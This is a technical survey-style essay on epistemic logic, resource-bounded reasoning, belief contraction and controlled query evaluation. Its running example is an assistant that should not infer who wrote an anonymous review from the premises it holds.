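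One repair is to add to the cluster the impossible world y from the previous section, where the base is true and f is false. The assistant can then grasp the topic of f without knowing f. Rossi and Rosenkranz reply that nothing guarantees that such worlds match what an agent can work out, and that choosing them to produce the right verdicts is reverse engineering. A designer may be entitled to do that when specifying a new agent, but then the assistant fails to know f because of y, and the topic plays no part.

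Silva (2024), in *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents*, combines the two approaches more systematically, using worlds like those in Levesque's logic together with Lewis's subject matters. The worlds distinguish contents that topics alone cannot, and the topics limit which distinctions matter. Silva notes as a limitation that the resulting logic still lets an agent join any two things it knows, so it would not prevent the agent from joining r and s.

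Silva also disagrees with Jago about trivial inferences, holding that a rational agent can fail to make one, for instance because the conclusion is irrelevant in the context. Trivial inferences also differ from one another, since inferring "A or B" from A may require a new concept, while inferring A from "A and B" never does. This makes a definite gap at f easier to accept, but only if f is irrelevant to what the assistant is doing. A missing concept can't explain the gap, because anyone who understands r∧s→f already understands f.

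*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* uses topics to model ignorance directly. In its logic of *ignorance whether*, an agent is ignorant whether φ if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if φ is true at some worlds it considers possible and false at others. The sentence f∨¬f distinguishes the two cases, because an agent that does not grasp the topic of f is ignorant whether f∨¬f, while an agent that grasps the topic but does not know whether f is true is not ignorant whether f∨¬f.

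An assistant that knows the whole base must also know f. To know r∧s→f, it must grasp the topic of f. To know all nine sentences, it must consider possible only worlds where they are all true, and f is true at every such world. The logic has one set of possible worlds for each state of the agent and no separate clusters, so the assistant cannot be ignorant of f in any other way.

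## Step-by-step deduction and limits on resources

Awareness sets, impossible worlds and clusters describe what the assistant believes at a given moment, but not how it infers one belief from another. Another group of logics includes each inference in the model. Most of them are designed to describe agents with limited time, memory or inference rules, and these limits might explain why an agent does not derive f.

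### A base and a set of rules

In Konolige's *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and his 1984 thesis, an agent believes whatever it can deduce from its initial beliefs with its own rules. These rules may be incomplete, so the agent may miss some logical consequences of its beliefs.

Suppose the assistant starts with the nine base sentences and has two rules, modus ponens and joining (inferring φ∧ψ from φ and ψ). With both rules, it can derive r, s, t, u, v and f. Without joining, it can still derive r, s, t and u, but not r∧s, so it cannot derive v or f. Without modus ponens, it can only join base sentences to one another. No choice among these rules lets it derive v without also letting it derive f.

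Konolige's thesis also includes a theory of "circumscriptive ignorance", which represents what an agent doesn't know by limiting the information available to it. Modelling the assistant this way would mean withholding a premise from it, which the retention condition forbids.

### Beliefs indexed by time

Konolige's agent immediately believes everything it can derive with its rules. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's *step logic*, now called *active logic*, gives the agent a different set of beliefs at each time step. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* describes this set as the sentences the agent has deduced so far. Each time step adds the results of one more step of reasoning.

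Suppose the assistant applies both rules in every possible way at each time step. Leaving out irrelevant conjunctions, its beliefs grow as follows:

| Time | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 0 | The nine base sentences |
| 1 | r, s |
| 2 | t, u, r∧s |
| 3 | f, v, t∧u |

The assistant has neither f nor v at time 2, and it has both at time 3. Reaching f and v takes three time steps instead of four because r and s arrive together.

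Halpern and colleagues also mention a version that allows only one inference per time step. The assistant could then derive r, s, r∧s and v at times 1 to 4 and stop, so it would have v but not f. But it could equally derive f at time 4 instead. Which conclusion comes first depends on how the assistant chooses its next inference, and the limit of one inference per step doesn't determine that choice.

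### Operators for reasoning

Duc introduced an operator for reasoning itself. The formula 〈F〉φ means that φ is true after some course of reasoning, and the closure axiom becomes:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ→ψ)) → 〈F〉Kψ

An agent that knows φ and φ→ψ can come to know ψ, but need not know it yet. Duc argues for this approach in a thesis section, *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, on the grounds that denying agents certain rules makes them too ignorant to be useful. There is also no accepted way to decide which inferences are obvious. Proof length, for example, is not a reliable measure because it depends on the proof system. Duc therefore recommends limiting how many times an agent can apply its rules, not which rules it has. On this approach, an assistant that knows the base can eventually know both v and f.

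Rasmussen uses a separate operator for each rule and attaches a cost to it. If modus ponens costs μ, then 〈MP〉^μ φ means that φ is true after *some* application of modus ponens, and [MP]^μ φ means that φ is true after *any* application. The assistant may learn r from its first application, but it may learn s instead, so 〈MP〉^μ Kr holds and [MP]^μ Kr does not. If joining (CI) costs κ, the logic proves that an assistant with the necessary premises satisfies:

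〈MP〉^μ 〈MP〉^μ 〈CI〉^κ 〈MP〉^μ Kv

It also proves the same formula with f in place of v. The total cost is 3μ+κ in both cases.

Bjerring and Skipper count reasoning steps without naming the rules. In their logic, 〈n〉Bφ means that the agent believes φ after some sequence of n reasoning steps. Their models contain impossible worlds, and reasoning replaces each one with an *expansion*, a world that keeps all its sentences and may add others that follow from them within n steps. A possible world is its own expansion, since it already contains all its consequences.

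Suppose the assistant considers two worlds possible: w, where all eight letters are true, and an impossible world that contains only the nine base sentences. It then believes only those nine sentences. One four-step expansion of the impossible world adds r, s, r∧s and v, and another adds r, s, r∧s and f. Since v and f are already true at w, both 〈4〉Bv and 〈4〉Bf are true. Both 〈3〉Bv and 〈3〉Bf are false.

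Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem is that if an agent can believe one premise after m₁ steps and another after m₂, and a conclusion follows from the two in n steps, then the agent can believe the conclusion after m₁+m₂+n steps. The assistant can reach r and s in one step each, so it can reach r∧s in three steps, and v or f in four.

### Charging for each inference

Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, objects that it is hard to justify any particular value of n, since it is unclear why n steps would be manageable but n+1 too many. Solaki's alternative, which builds on joint work with Sonja Smets, specifies how much of several resources, such as time and memory, each inference uses. The agent has a limited capacity in each resource and can apply a rule only if the rule is available to it and it has enough capacity left in every resource. Each application reduces the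 agent's capacity by the amount used.

In Solaki's example, Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She knows that any card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The first card shows an A, so by modus ponens it has an even number. The second shows a 7, so by modus tollens (inferring ¬φ from φ→ψ and ¬ψ) it does not have a vowel. Modus ponens takes one unit of time and two of memory, while modus tollens takes three of time and two of memory. Alice starts with five units of time and four of memory, so she can make both inferences and has one unit of time left. The numbers are illustrative, but Solaki cites experimental evidence that people find modus tollens harder.

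Suppose joining takes the assistant as much time and memory as modus ponens. Deriving v and deriving f then each take four units of time and eight of memory. With exactly that capacity, the assistant can derive either one but not both. If it chooses v, it has nothing left for the final step to f, or for deriving t or u.

As in Bjerring and Skipper's logic, an inference adds sentences to impossible worlds, but it can also eliminate a world by exposing a contradiction. If w and the earlier impossible world y are the only worlds the assistant considers possible, one application of modus ponens eliminates y, and the assistant then knows f.

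Putting a cost on information instead of inference does not help either. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev 2024) models perfect reasoners who pay to learn whether a sentence is true. Tautologies are free, and equivalent sentences must have the same cost, but the model does not otherwise relate the cost of a conclusion to the costs of its premises. Suppose the assistant knows the seven conditionals and has a budget of 2. Asking about p costs 1, asking about q costs 1, and asking about f costs 100. The assistant can learn p and q within its budget, and since its reasoning is free, it then knows f.

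### Why a uniform limit cannot select

None of these limits separates v from f. Any derivation of v that does not use t∧u→f, which v never needs, becomes a derivation of f from the base when the letters v and f are swapped throughout. The swap turns r∧s→v into r∧s→f and vice versa, and it leaves the other six base sentences unchanged, so every line is still either a base sentence or a correct application of the same rule as before.

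The two derivations have the same number of steps, use the same rules in the same order, and contain sentences of the same length. A limit that depends only on these features cannot allow v and rule out f. This applies to limits on steps, time, the resources each general rule uses, and the memory that premises take up. The second route to f, through t and u, makes f harder to exclude.

The argument relies on the symmetry of the example. If the base did not contain r∧s→f, the shortest derivation of f would take six steps, and an overall limit of four or five would allow v but not f. A step limit can work when the forbidden consequence takes more steps to derive than anything the agent needs. A designer usually can't count on that, and the limit would have to cover all the agent's reasoning, not just its reasoning about one question.

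### Restricting particular applications

Only a restriction that depends on f itself can separate f from v. With only modus ponens and joining, exactly two applications can produce f, one from r∧s and r∧s→f and the other from t∧u and t∧u→f. If the designer removes these two applications, the assistant never derives f, however long it reasons. It still keeps both rules about Dana and can derive the other seven letters and all their conjunctions.

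The definitions allow this. In Solaki's logic, a "rule" is a particular inference, so inferring r from p and p→r is a different rule from inferring s from q and q→s. Solaki defines rules this way because some applications of modus ponens may be harder than others. The available rules must all preserve truth, but they need not include every rule that does. Bjerring and Skipper leave the choice of rules open, and their main results require only that extra premises never block an inference. The restricted rules meet that requirement.

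The restriction also changes the distance condition. Bjerring and Skipper define a trivial consequence relative to the agent's own rules, so under the restricted rules f is not a trivial consequence of the assistant's beliefs for any number of steps. If the region consists of the seven letters other than f and all conjunctions of them, all four conditions for selective non-inference hold, and the collapse argument no longer leads to f, because the assistant can believe everything its rules can reach without believing f. But f is still one step away by ordinary modus ponens. A person who read the assistant's beliefs could take that step, and so could the assistant if it acquired the unrestricted rule.

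A larger region needs more rules, and these may allow new derivations of f. For example, a rule that turns φ∧ψ→χ into φ→(ψ→χ) lets the assistant infer r→(s→f) from r∧s→f. Modus ponens with r then gives s→f, and modus ponens with s gives f, without either of the two forbidden applications. It would be safer to forbid any inference whose conclusion is f, but the designer would still have to recognise sentences that mean the same as f, such as f∨f.

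Solaki's logic also lets the designer leave the two inferences available but make them require more resources than the assistant has. Solaki draws on psychology to justify resource requirements, including how long people take over an inference and how complex its premises are. By these measures, the last step to f should require the same resources as the last step to v, so setting a higher requirement for f would really be a way of prohibiting that step.

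### An algorithm that answers "?"

Halpern and colleagues give the agent an algorithm for working out what it knows. The agent's state consists of this algorithm and the data it uses. Given a sentence φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ exactly when the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means the agent can't compute whether it knows φ.

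An algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for sentences the agent implicitly knows, and "No" only for sentences the agent does not implicitly know. An algorithm that always returns "?" is therefore sound. An algorithm is *complete* if it never returns "?". Halpern and colleagues also define completeness for a chosen set of sentences, since a program may need to answer only certain questions.

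For the review, the assistant's data could be the nine base sentences, and its algorithm could work as follows:

1. If φ is one of the nine base sentences, answer "Yes".
2. If φ is any other sentence that contains f, answer "?".
3. Otherwise, go through the 128 ways of making the other seven letters true or false, and keep those that make all seven f-free base sentences true. Answer "Yes" if φ is true in every case that remains, and "No" otherwise.

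Only one case remains at the third step, and all seven letters are true in it. The algorithm is therefore sound, and it is complete for sentences that do not contain f. It returns "Yes" for v and "?" for f. Returning "No" for f would be unsound, because the assistant implicitly knows f.

The assistant's explicit knowledge is again the set S, which consists of the base and all its f-free consequences. Halpern and colleagues point out a close connection with awareness logic. If an agent counts as aware of φ whenever its algorithm returns "Yes" or "No" for φ, and the algorithm is sound, then the agent explicitly knows exactly those sentences that it implicitly knows and is aware of.

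Although "?" is supposed to mean that the agent cannot compute the answer, the definition does not require the computation to be difficult. In an example from *Algorithmic Knowledge*, an eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted message but does not have the key. The message is implicit in what the eavesdropper knows, but recovering it would take an enormous amount of computation. For f, the assistant would only need to check twice as many cases, and its algorithm answers "?" because the designer wrote the second instruction.

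By contrast, Halpern and colleagues describe an algorithm that does save computation. It is based on Levesque's logic of explicit belief and runs in time polynomial in the length of its input when the sentences are in a standard form. Because that logic lacks modus ponens, the algorithm would return "?" for both f and v.

Explicit knowledge depends only on the algorithm's answers. Like the awareness filter, a second algorithm could work out that f is true and still return "?", and the assistant's explicit knowledge would be the same. Halpern and colleagues assume that each run of an algorithm takes place within a single round, and they suggest splitting longer computations across several states. A designer who cares whether the assistant ever derives f would have to split the computation in this way, so that the model records the intermediate results.

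### Whether a known fact has a feasible proof

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Artemov and Kuznets propose testing an epistemic logic by asking whether the facts it says an agent knows have proofs of feasible size. Artemov and Kuznets define two versions of this test in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*:

- **Weak test:** There is a single polynomial P such that, whenever the logic proves a statement A that says "F is known", F has a proof no longer than P(|A|), where |A| is the length of A.
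- **Strong test:** A polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from the statement A.

The limit depends on the length of A, not of F, because a statement about knowledge may include the evidence for that knowledge. Artemov and Kuznets observe that stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone know it. But the proof term that the program Coq produced for the four colour theorem contains enough information for a computer to check the result.

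Hintikka's logic almost certainly fails both tests. The statement KF is only one symbol longer than F, and the logic proves KF for every tautology F. If it passed the weak test, every tautology of propositional logic would have a proof of polynomial length. This would imply that the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The tests apply only to sentences the logic can prove. It cannot prove f alone, but it can prove B→f in a few lines, where B is the conjunction of the nine base sentences. Even if the designer replaced p→r with a chain of k conditionals, the number of derivation steps would grow only in proportion to k. Deriving f is therefore feasible, especially once f is a single step away, so infeasibility does not explain why the assistant lacks it.

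Neither test requires the assistant to have f. Both check whether known sentences have feasible proofs, not whether an agent knows everything it could feasibly prove. A logic that attributes no knowledge to the agent therefore passes automatically. The paper's ideal agent must meet a stronger requirement. It is like a correctly written program that has all the relevant information and subroutines and cannot deceive itself, so only a lack of resources can keep it from knowing something. The assistant lacks f for another reason, so it is not an agent of this kind.

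### Unable to infer, or simply not inferring

An assistant with restricted rules cannot infer f, but in the logics of Duc, Rasmussen, and Bjerring and Skipper, an agent can be able to infer f without doing so. Bjerring and Skipper's logic also has an operator [n], where [n]Bφ means that the agent believes φ after *any* n steps of reasoning. Since one way to reason is to infer nothing new, [n]Bφ is true only if the agent already believes φ. An assistant that believes only the base therefore satisfies 〈4〉Bf but not [4]Bf.

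Artemov and Kuznets likewise point out that the agent in Duc's logics need not make the effort and can "sit on its hands". Rasmussen describes a logic by Ågotnes in which an agent that knows a rule and its premises may derive the conclusion "if she chooses to". These logics allow the agent to choose but do not represent what the choice depends on.

We can describe the answer "?" as inability or refusal, depending on whether we count the second instruction as part of the agent or as a restriction on it. The assistant as a whole cannot answer "Yes" to f, because its algorithm never does, but the part of the algorithm that checks cases could handle f with a small extension.

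The best example of an agent that doesn't draw an available inference comes from distributed computing. Halpern and colleagues describe a process A that keeps sending a message to B until B acknowledges it. Before the acknowledgement arrives, A may receive something from a third process, C, that C could have sent only if B already had the message. A could then infer that B has the message and stop, but its program checks only for the acknowledgement, so it keeps sending. A has enough time and memory to make the inference, but its designer had no need for it. The inference would do no harm in A's case, whereas the assistant's designer needs to be sure that the chosen inference never happens.

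### Keeping f out over time

Halpern and colleagues represent time with *runs*. A run is one complete history that gives the agent's state at every moment, and a system is a set of runs. In these terms, the assistant should never explicitly know f in any run, but it should come to know v in every run where it needs to.

If the assistant remembers its results, a limit on each round of reasoning only delays f. Suppose it can take three steps per question. On the first question, it can derive r, s and r∧s. On the second, it can derive both f and v, which are each one step away. With a limit of one step per question, it could not derive f until at least the fourth question. If the assistant instead forgot its results after each question, a limit of three steps would permanently prevent it from deriving f, but also from deriving v. With a limit of four, it could derive either one on every question.

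Solaki's basic model puts a lifetime limit on inference, because inference uses up capacity and nothing restores it. An assistant that has used all its capacity on v will never derive f, but it will never derive anything else either, which makes it useless for later questions.

Removing particular applications of a rule works better. In Solaki's model, making an inference changes the agent's capacity and the worlds it considers possible, but not the set of available rules. A removed application therefore stays missing as long as the assistant can't learn new rules. Solaki considers such learning in a later chapter. Algorithmic knowledge has the same weakness, because Halpern and colleagues allow an agent to use different algorithms at different times and to devise new ones from the information it receives. An assistant whose present algorithm returns "?" for f might later use one that returns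 "Yes", so the designer has to restrict every algorithm the assistant could ever use.

Duc's logic cannot express that the assistant could derive f but permanently refuses to. The natural way to say that it will never know f is [F]¬Kf, which means that it does not know f after any course of reasoning. But this formula is the negation of 〈F〉Kf, and 〈F〉Kf holds for any agent that knows the base and keeps its full reasoning ability.

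The designer can use runs to describe such an assistant, giving it unrestricted modus ponens and joining but including only runs in which it never takes the last step to f. It could still infer f by its rules. This seems the most accurate description of a standing refusal, but it only lists the permitted histories. To build the assistant, the designer would also need a *guard*, a procedure that checks each candidate conclusion before the assistant can have it.

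## How many premises must go to block one conclusion

The designer needs no guard if f does not follow from the assistant's beliefs. The assistant can then apply every rule of inference without limit and still not identify Dana. For this, the designer has to drop the retention condition and remove some of the nine base sentences, which makes the assistant ignorant of who wrote the review. Removing one sentence can be enough, but the assistant may then be unable to derive some harmless conclusions as well.

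### Kernels and cuts

*Belief revision* is the branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change. Giving up a sentence without adding a new one is called *contraction*. The standard theory, from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985), deals mainly with closed sets of beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson's *kernel contraction* suits the review better because it works directly on a base.

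A *kernel* of f is a subset of the base that implies f and has no smaller subset that does. The review has two:

- p, q, p→r, q→s, r∧s→f
- p, q, p→r, q→s, r→u, s→t, t∧u→f

Only r∧s→v belongs to neither. Kernel contraction removes at least one sentence from every kernel (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). A *cut* is a set that contains at least one member of every kernel, and it is minimal if putting back any of its sentences would let f follow again.

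Each of p, q, p→r and q→s is in both kernels, so removing any one of them is enough. A minimal cut that spares all four has to take r∧s→f from the shorter kernel and one of r→u, s→t and t∧u→f from the longer one. That makes seven minimal cuts:

| Minimal cut | Harmless letters lost | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
| {p} | p, r, u, v | 4 |
| {p→r} | r, u, v | 3 |
| {q} | q, s, t, v | 4 |
| {q→s} | s, t, v | 3 |
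| {r∧s→f, r→u} | u | 1 |
| {r∧s→f, s→t} | t | 1 |
| {r∧s→f, t∧u→f} | none | 0 |

The number of sentences removed is therefore a poor measure of cost. The four smallest cuts do the most damage, and the only harmless one removes two sentences. Even that one has a cost, since the assistant no longer knows that only Dana fits the description it still holds. (These are the same two rules that forgetting the letter f deletes.)

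The other six cuts also leave f easy to derive again. Without p, the base still implies p→f, so the assistant can name Dana as soon as a user mentions that the review came from the Lisbon office's upload page. Removing r∧s→f and r→u leaves u→f, "if the author speaks Portuguese, the author is Dana". If both rules about Dana are removed, adding a sentence that doesn't contain f can't make f derivable again unless that sentence contradicts something the assistant believes.

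The cuts also depend on how the designer wrote the base. If it contained the single sentence p∧q instead of p and q, removing that sentence would lose all seven harmless letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, whose beliefs initially have the same consequences but different bases. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first and also believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

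Finding cuts is easy in the review but can be hard in a large base. If each of ten links in a chain of reasoning can rest on either of two sentences, there are 1,024 kernels, but removing both sentences behind one link is enough to block the conclusion. Finding a smallest cut is NP-hard in general, even with a complete list of kernels. Researchers have nevertheless computed cuts for facts that a language model should not be able to deduce.

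### Choosing what to give up

Alchourrón and colleagues frame the choice as one of what to keep. A *remainder* is a subset of the beliefs that does not imply f, but would if any missing belief were added back. In the review, the base has seven remainders, one for each minimal cut. *Partial meet contraction* selects the remainders most worth keeping and retains only the sentences they share. Selecting one remainder means choosing one minimal cut. A designer with no reason to prefer any remainder could select all seven, but then only r∧s→v would survive.

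Kernel contraction is more permissive than partial meet contraction. It lets the designer remove r∧s→f from one kernel and p from the other, even though removing p alone would have broken both. Partial meet contraction never gives this result, because no combination of minimal cuts removes exactly those two sentences.

Neither method determines which beliefs matter most. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by *epistemic entrenchment*, which measures how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. An agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it should usually keep general laws and give up individual facts. This is bad advice for the review, where giving up p or q loses four harmless letters and giving up the two rules about Dana loses none. The advice suits an agent that has reason to doubt f and wants to correct its beliefs, but the assistant's designer wants to remove f for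 a different reason, even though it is true and well supported.

### Removing a conclusion impartially from a closed set

In the original theory, the agent's beliefs form a closed set K, which contains every consequence of the base. Impartial removal, called *full meet contraction*, keeps only the sentences that belong to every remainder of K. Nebel's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (1989) includes a simple result about it as a lemma.

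*Suppose K is closed and contains f, and f is not a logical truth. Then the sentences that belong to every remainder of K are exactly the sentences in K that also follow from ¬f.*

The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose z is in K and follows from ¬f, but some remainder lacks z. Adding z would make that remainder imply f, so it already implies z→f. Since z follows from ¬f, it is also a logical truth that ¬z implies f. The remainder therefore implies f whether z is true or false, which contradicts the definition of a remainder. So every remainder contains z.
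2. Suppose z is in K but does not follow from ¬f. K contains f, so it also contains the weaker sentence z→f. That sentence does not imply f by itself, because if it did, ¬z would imply f, and ¬f would then imply z. Some remainder therefore contains z→f. It cannot also contain z, since modus ponens would give f. So at least one remainder lacks z.

In the review example, the assistant loses all nine base sentences, because none of them follows from "the author is not Dana". It also loses every harmless letter. Apart from logical truths, it keeps only sentences such as f→p, "if the author is Dana, the review came from the Lisbon office's upload page". Before the contraction, it considered only the world w possible. Afterwards, it also considers possible all 128 worlds where f is false.

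So much disappears because K contains many sentences that nobody would count as beliefs in their own right. Since f is in K, so is v→f, "if the internal review policy applies, the author is Dana". The assistant's only reason to believe this is f itself. An impartial procedure still treats v→f the same as v, and because the two together imply f, it removes both. For the same reason, it removes every other belief that does not follow from ¬f. By contrast, impartial removal from the base at least kept r∧s→v, which no derivation of f needs.

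Nebel concludes that full meet contraction removes too much. If an agent used it to remove f before adding ¬f, the agent would then believe only ¬f and its consequences.

At the other extreme, the agent can keep a single remainder. K has 128 remainders, one for each world where f is false, and choosing one adds only that world to w. If the added world differs from w only in making f false, the assistant keeps every belief that doesn't mention f, as it does when the designer removes the two rules about Dana from the base. Nebel objects that keeping one remainder usually preserves too much, because an agent that did so and then adopted ¬f would have a definite opinion on every question, including those it had left open. The objection has little force here, because the base already settles all eight letters.

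Partial meet contraction covers both extremes and everything between them. On closed sets, partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six postulates. The most disputed is *Recovery*, which says that giving up a sentence and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The person later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, though nothing now supports them.

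Contraction on a base need not obey Recovery. If the designer removes p and a user then says that Dana wrote the review, the assistant believes f again but does not regain p.

### Keeping a secret from someone who reasons

Controlled query evaluation, which keeps a database from revealing secrets to users who can reason, addresses a similar problem. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet introduced it in 1983. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which users know the general rules but not the data, and only administrators can see the policy that the censor enforces.

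In the review, suppose again that the seven conditionals are public rules. The database stores p and q, the other six letters follow, and the policy protects only f. The designer can't take back a rule that users already know, so the only minimal cuts left are {p} and {q}. Each cut loses four harmless letters, but a censor can lose slightly fewer.

*Indistinguishability in controlled query evaluation over prioritized description logic ontologies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2025) defines a *secret* as a minimal set of facts that violates the policy when combined with the public rules. Secrets are like kernels, except that they contain only facts. The review has ten secrets. One is f by itself, and the other nine are the pairs that are enough to identify Dana, each combining one of p, r and u with one of q, s and t.

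A censor must withhold at least one member of every secret. If it releases any of p, r and u, it must withhold all of q, s and t, but it can still release the rest of p, r and u. The review therefore has two optimal censors, {p, r, u, v} and {q, s, t, v}.

Cima and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs an optimal censor. It computes every fact that follows from the data and the rules, then goes through them in a fixed order, releasing each one unless this would violate the policy. In alphabetical order, it withholds f, releases p, withholds q, releases r, withholds s and t, and releases u and v. If q came first, the algorithm would produce the other optimal censor.

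Removing q from the base also removes v, because base contraction keeps a derived belief only if the remaining base still implies it. A censor can withhold the premises of v, including q, from a user and still release v, because v does not imply r∧s.

### Choosing between censors

Nothing in the review favours one optimal censor over the other. Lembo, Rosati and Savo (2019), in *Revisiting Controlled Query Evaluation in Description Logics*, avoid the choice by confirming only what follows under every optimal censor. In their example, a pharmacy wants to hide whether any customer buys both medicine A and medicine B, since that may reveal an embarrassing disease. One customer has bought both, and another has bought only A. An optimal censor that releases stored facts must hide one of the first customer's purchases. Some of these censors hide A and others hide B, so the system does not confirm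 either purchase. It confirms that this customer bought something, because that follows whichever purchase is hidden.

A simpler method keeps only the facts that all optimal censors release, and answers questions from those alone. In the review, this *intersection* is {v}. The two methods give different answers to "p or q", which follows under both optimal censors, since one releases p and the other q, but does not follow from v.

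Cima and colleagues also let a designer rank some kinds of fact above others. For example, if the designer preferred to release facts about location, the database could release p, r and u as well as v.

### Forbidden patterns, refusals and lies

Cuenca Grau and colleagues describe two ways to implement a censor. A *view* is an altered copy of the data, and the censor returns a correct answer only if that answer also follows from the copy. For the review, p, r, u and v follow from the view {p, v} and the public rules. An *obstruction* is a list of forbidden query patterns, and the censor blocks any answer that implies one of them. Forbidding f, q, s and t has the same effect as using the view {p, v}.

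Forbidding only f and the nine pairs would not be enough. A user could ask about r in one question and s in another, and the censor would confirm both, because it checks each answer separately. The designer has to choose patterns that stay safe however the user combines the answers.

A database can also refuse to answer or lie. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) compares refusal, lying and a mixture of the two, against users who reason from earlier answers and from what they already know. Both methods affect more than the protected fact. Suppose the database has confirmed r and then falsely answers that the author is not Dana. The public rules now imply that q, s and t are false, so the database must deny those as well or the user will notice the contradiction. If the database refused to answer whether Dana is the author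 only when she is, the refusal would reveal that she is, so it must also refuse in some cases where the truthful answer would be harmless.

### Answers that look the same

Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2020), in *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability*, show that *indistinguishability* is a stronger test of secrecy than preventing users from deducing a protected fact from the answers. For every possible set of data, the censor must give the same answers as it would for some set that does not violate the policy. A user then cannot tell whether the database contains a secret at all.

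Suppose, adapting an example from the 2025 paper, that the only stored fact is that Dana wrote the review, and that the policy protects this fact. A censor that can answer questions about "someone" may confirm that someone wrote the review without naming anyone. This answer doesn't logically imply that Dana wrote it, but a user who knows the policy can work that out, because the censor would have no reason to withhold the name if anyone else were the recorded author.

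Optimal censors that release only particular facts avoid this problem. The proof in Cima and colleagues uses the released facts as the harmless alternative. If a user of the review database sees p, r, u and v, the data might consist of only those four facts, and f does not follow from them.

This protection works only if the user considers the alternative possible. If users knew that the internal review policy applied only to Lisbon authors with access to the data, v would imply r∧s, and therefore f. The designer would have to add that knowledge to the public rules, and the censor could no longer release v.

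The 2024 paper by Cima and colleagues shows that a database can also reveal the secret by confirming whatever follows under every optimal censor. Suppose a user asks three questions, and the review database confirms "p or q" but neither p nor q. If the data did not imply f, the censor would have no reason to withhold anything, and it would confirm whichever of p and q was true. The user can therefore infer that something is being withheld, and anyone who knows that the policy protects only f can conclude that Dana wrote the review. Answering from the intersection {v} avoids this leak because the database then does not confirm "p or q".

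### What it costs to compute the answers

Most of the recent complexity results concern DL-Lite, a language for general rules designed to be simple enough for databases to answer queries quickly. A DL-Lite rule has only one condition, so the language allows p→r but not r∧s→v, and the results do not cover the review exactly as it stands. They measure how the required computation grows with the amount of data when the rules, the policy and the question stay fixed.

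| Method | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use one optimal censor | Polynomial time | The choice of censor may be arbitrary |
| Confirm what follows under every optimal censor | coNP-complete | Answers containing "or" can reveal a secret |
| Answer from the intersection | AC⁰ | The database confirms less |

No known algorithm for a coNP-complete problem avoids exponential time in the worst case. AC⁰ is a class of very easy problems that includes answering a fixed query in ordinary database software. Cima and colleagues prove that a system can translate each question into such a query and run it on the original data. They also find a way to account for the designer's preferences that stays in AC⁰, so the database can release more information without becoming harder to query.

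The 2024 paper allows conditional policies, such as one that lets users learn that a patient was admitted to hospital only if they can also learn that the patient consented. Answering from the intersection then becomes coNP-complete too, but it returns to AC⁰ if the policy is *acyclic*, which roughly means that permission to release one kind of fact never depends, through other facts, on permission to release the same kind.

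Building an optimal view can be harder still. Cuenca Grau and colleagues prove that for Datalog, a rule language that does allow several conditions, no algorithm can always decide whether an optimal view exists. Sometimes none exists, because the database could safely confirm an endless series of larger and larger patterns, and no finite copy of the data supports them all.

### The system still holds the conclusion

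A censor hides f only from users, and the system still holds it. The algorithm for constructing an optimal censor first derives every fact that follows from the data, including f.

The designer could instead give the assistant the view {p, v} in place of the data. The assistant could then reason without restriction from p, v and the seven public rules and would never derive f. But another component has to build the view. To establish that v is true, that component has to derive r∧s from the original data, and if it also has the rules about Dana, it can then derive f in one more step.

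## Recognising forbidden conclusions and proving theorems without them

A guard that checks each conclusion can leave all nine base sentences in place. This takes extra computation, because the guard must recognise every sentence it should block and the assistant must derive its harmless conclusions without using the blocked ones.

### What the guard has to recognise

As with the awareness set, no finite list of exceptions is enough, because infinitely many sentences imply f. Some of them look unlike f. For example, neither p→f nor ¬p→f implies f by itself, but (p→f)∧(¬p→f) is equivalent to f because p is either true or false. Blocking every sentence that contains the letter f would block too much, including f→u, "if the author is Dana, the author speaks Portuguese", which doesn't reveal who wrote the review.

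The guard therefore has to test whether a candidate implies f, and the designer has to decide which other sentences the test may use. If the test uses the whole base, the guard blocks every candidate, because the base implies f on its own. If the test uses only the candidate, the guard allows r∧s, which is one step away from f. A compromise is to use the seven conditionals but not p or q. The guard then blocks r∧s, t∧u and p∧q, and allows r, s and v.

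Blocking r∧s prevents the usual derivation of v, but the assistant may still be able to infer r→(s→v) from r∧s→v and derive v through s→v. The guard allows all of these lines. It also allows s→f, which does not imply f without further facts about the author, so the assistant can still get within one step of f.

### How hard the test is

Let θ be any sentence without the letter f, and suppose the guard has to check the candidate f∨¬θ.

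1. If θ is a tautology, ¬θ is never true, so f∨¬θ is equivalent to f and the guard must block it.
2. If θ is not a tautology, some assignment of truth values makes ¬θ true. Since θ does not contain f, we can also make f false there. The candidate is then true and f is false, so the candidate does not imply f and the guard should allow it.

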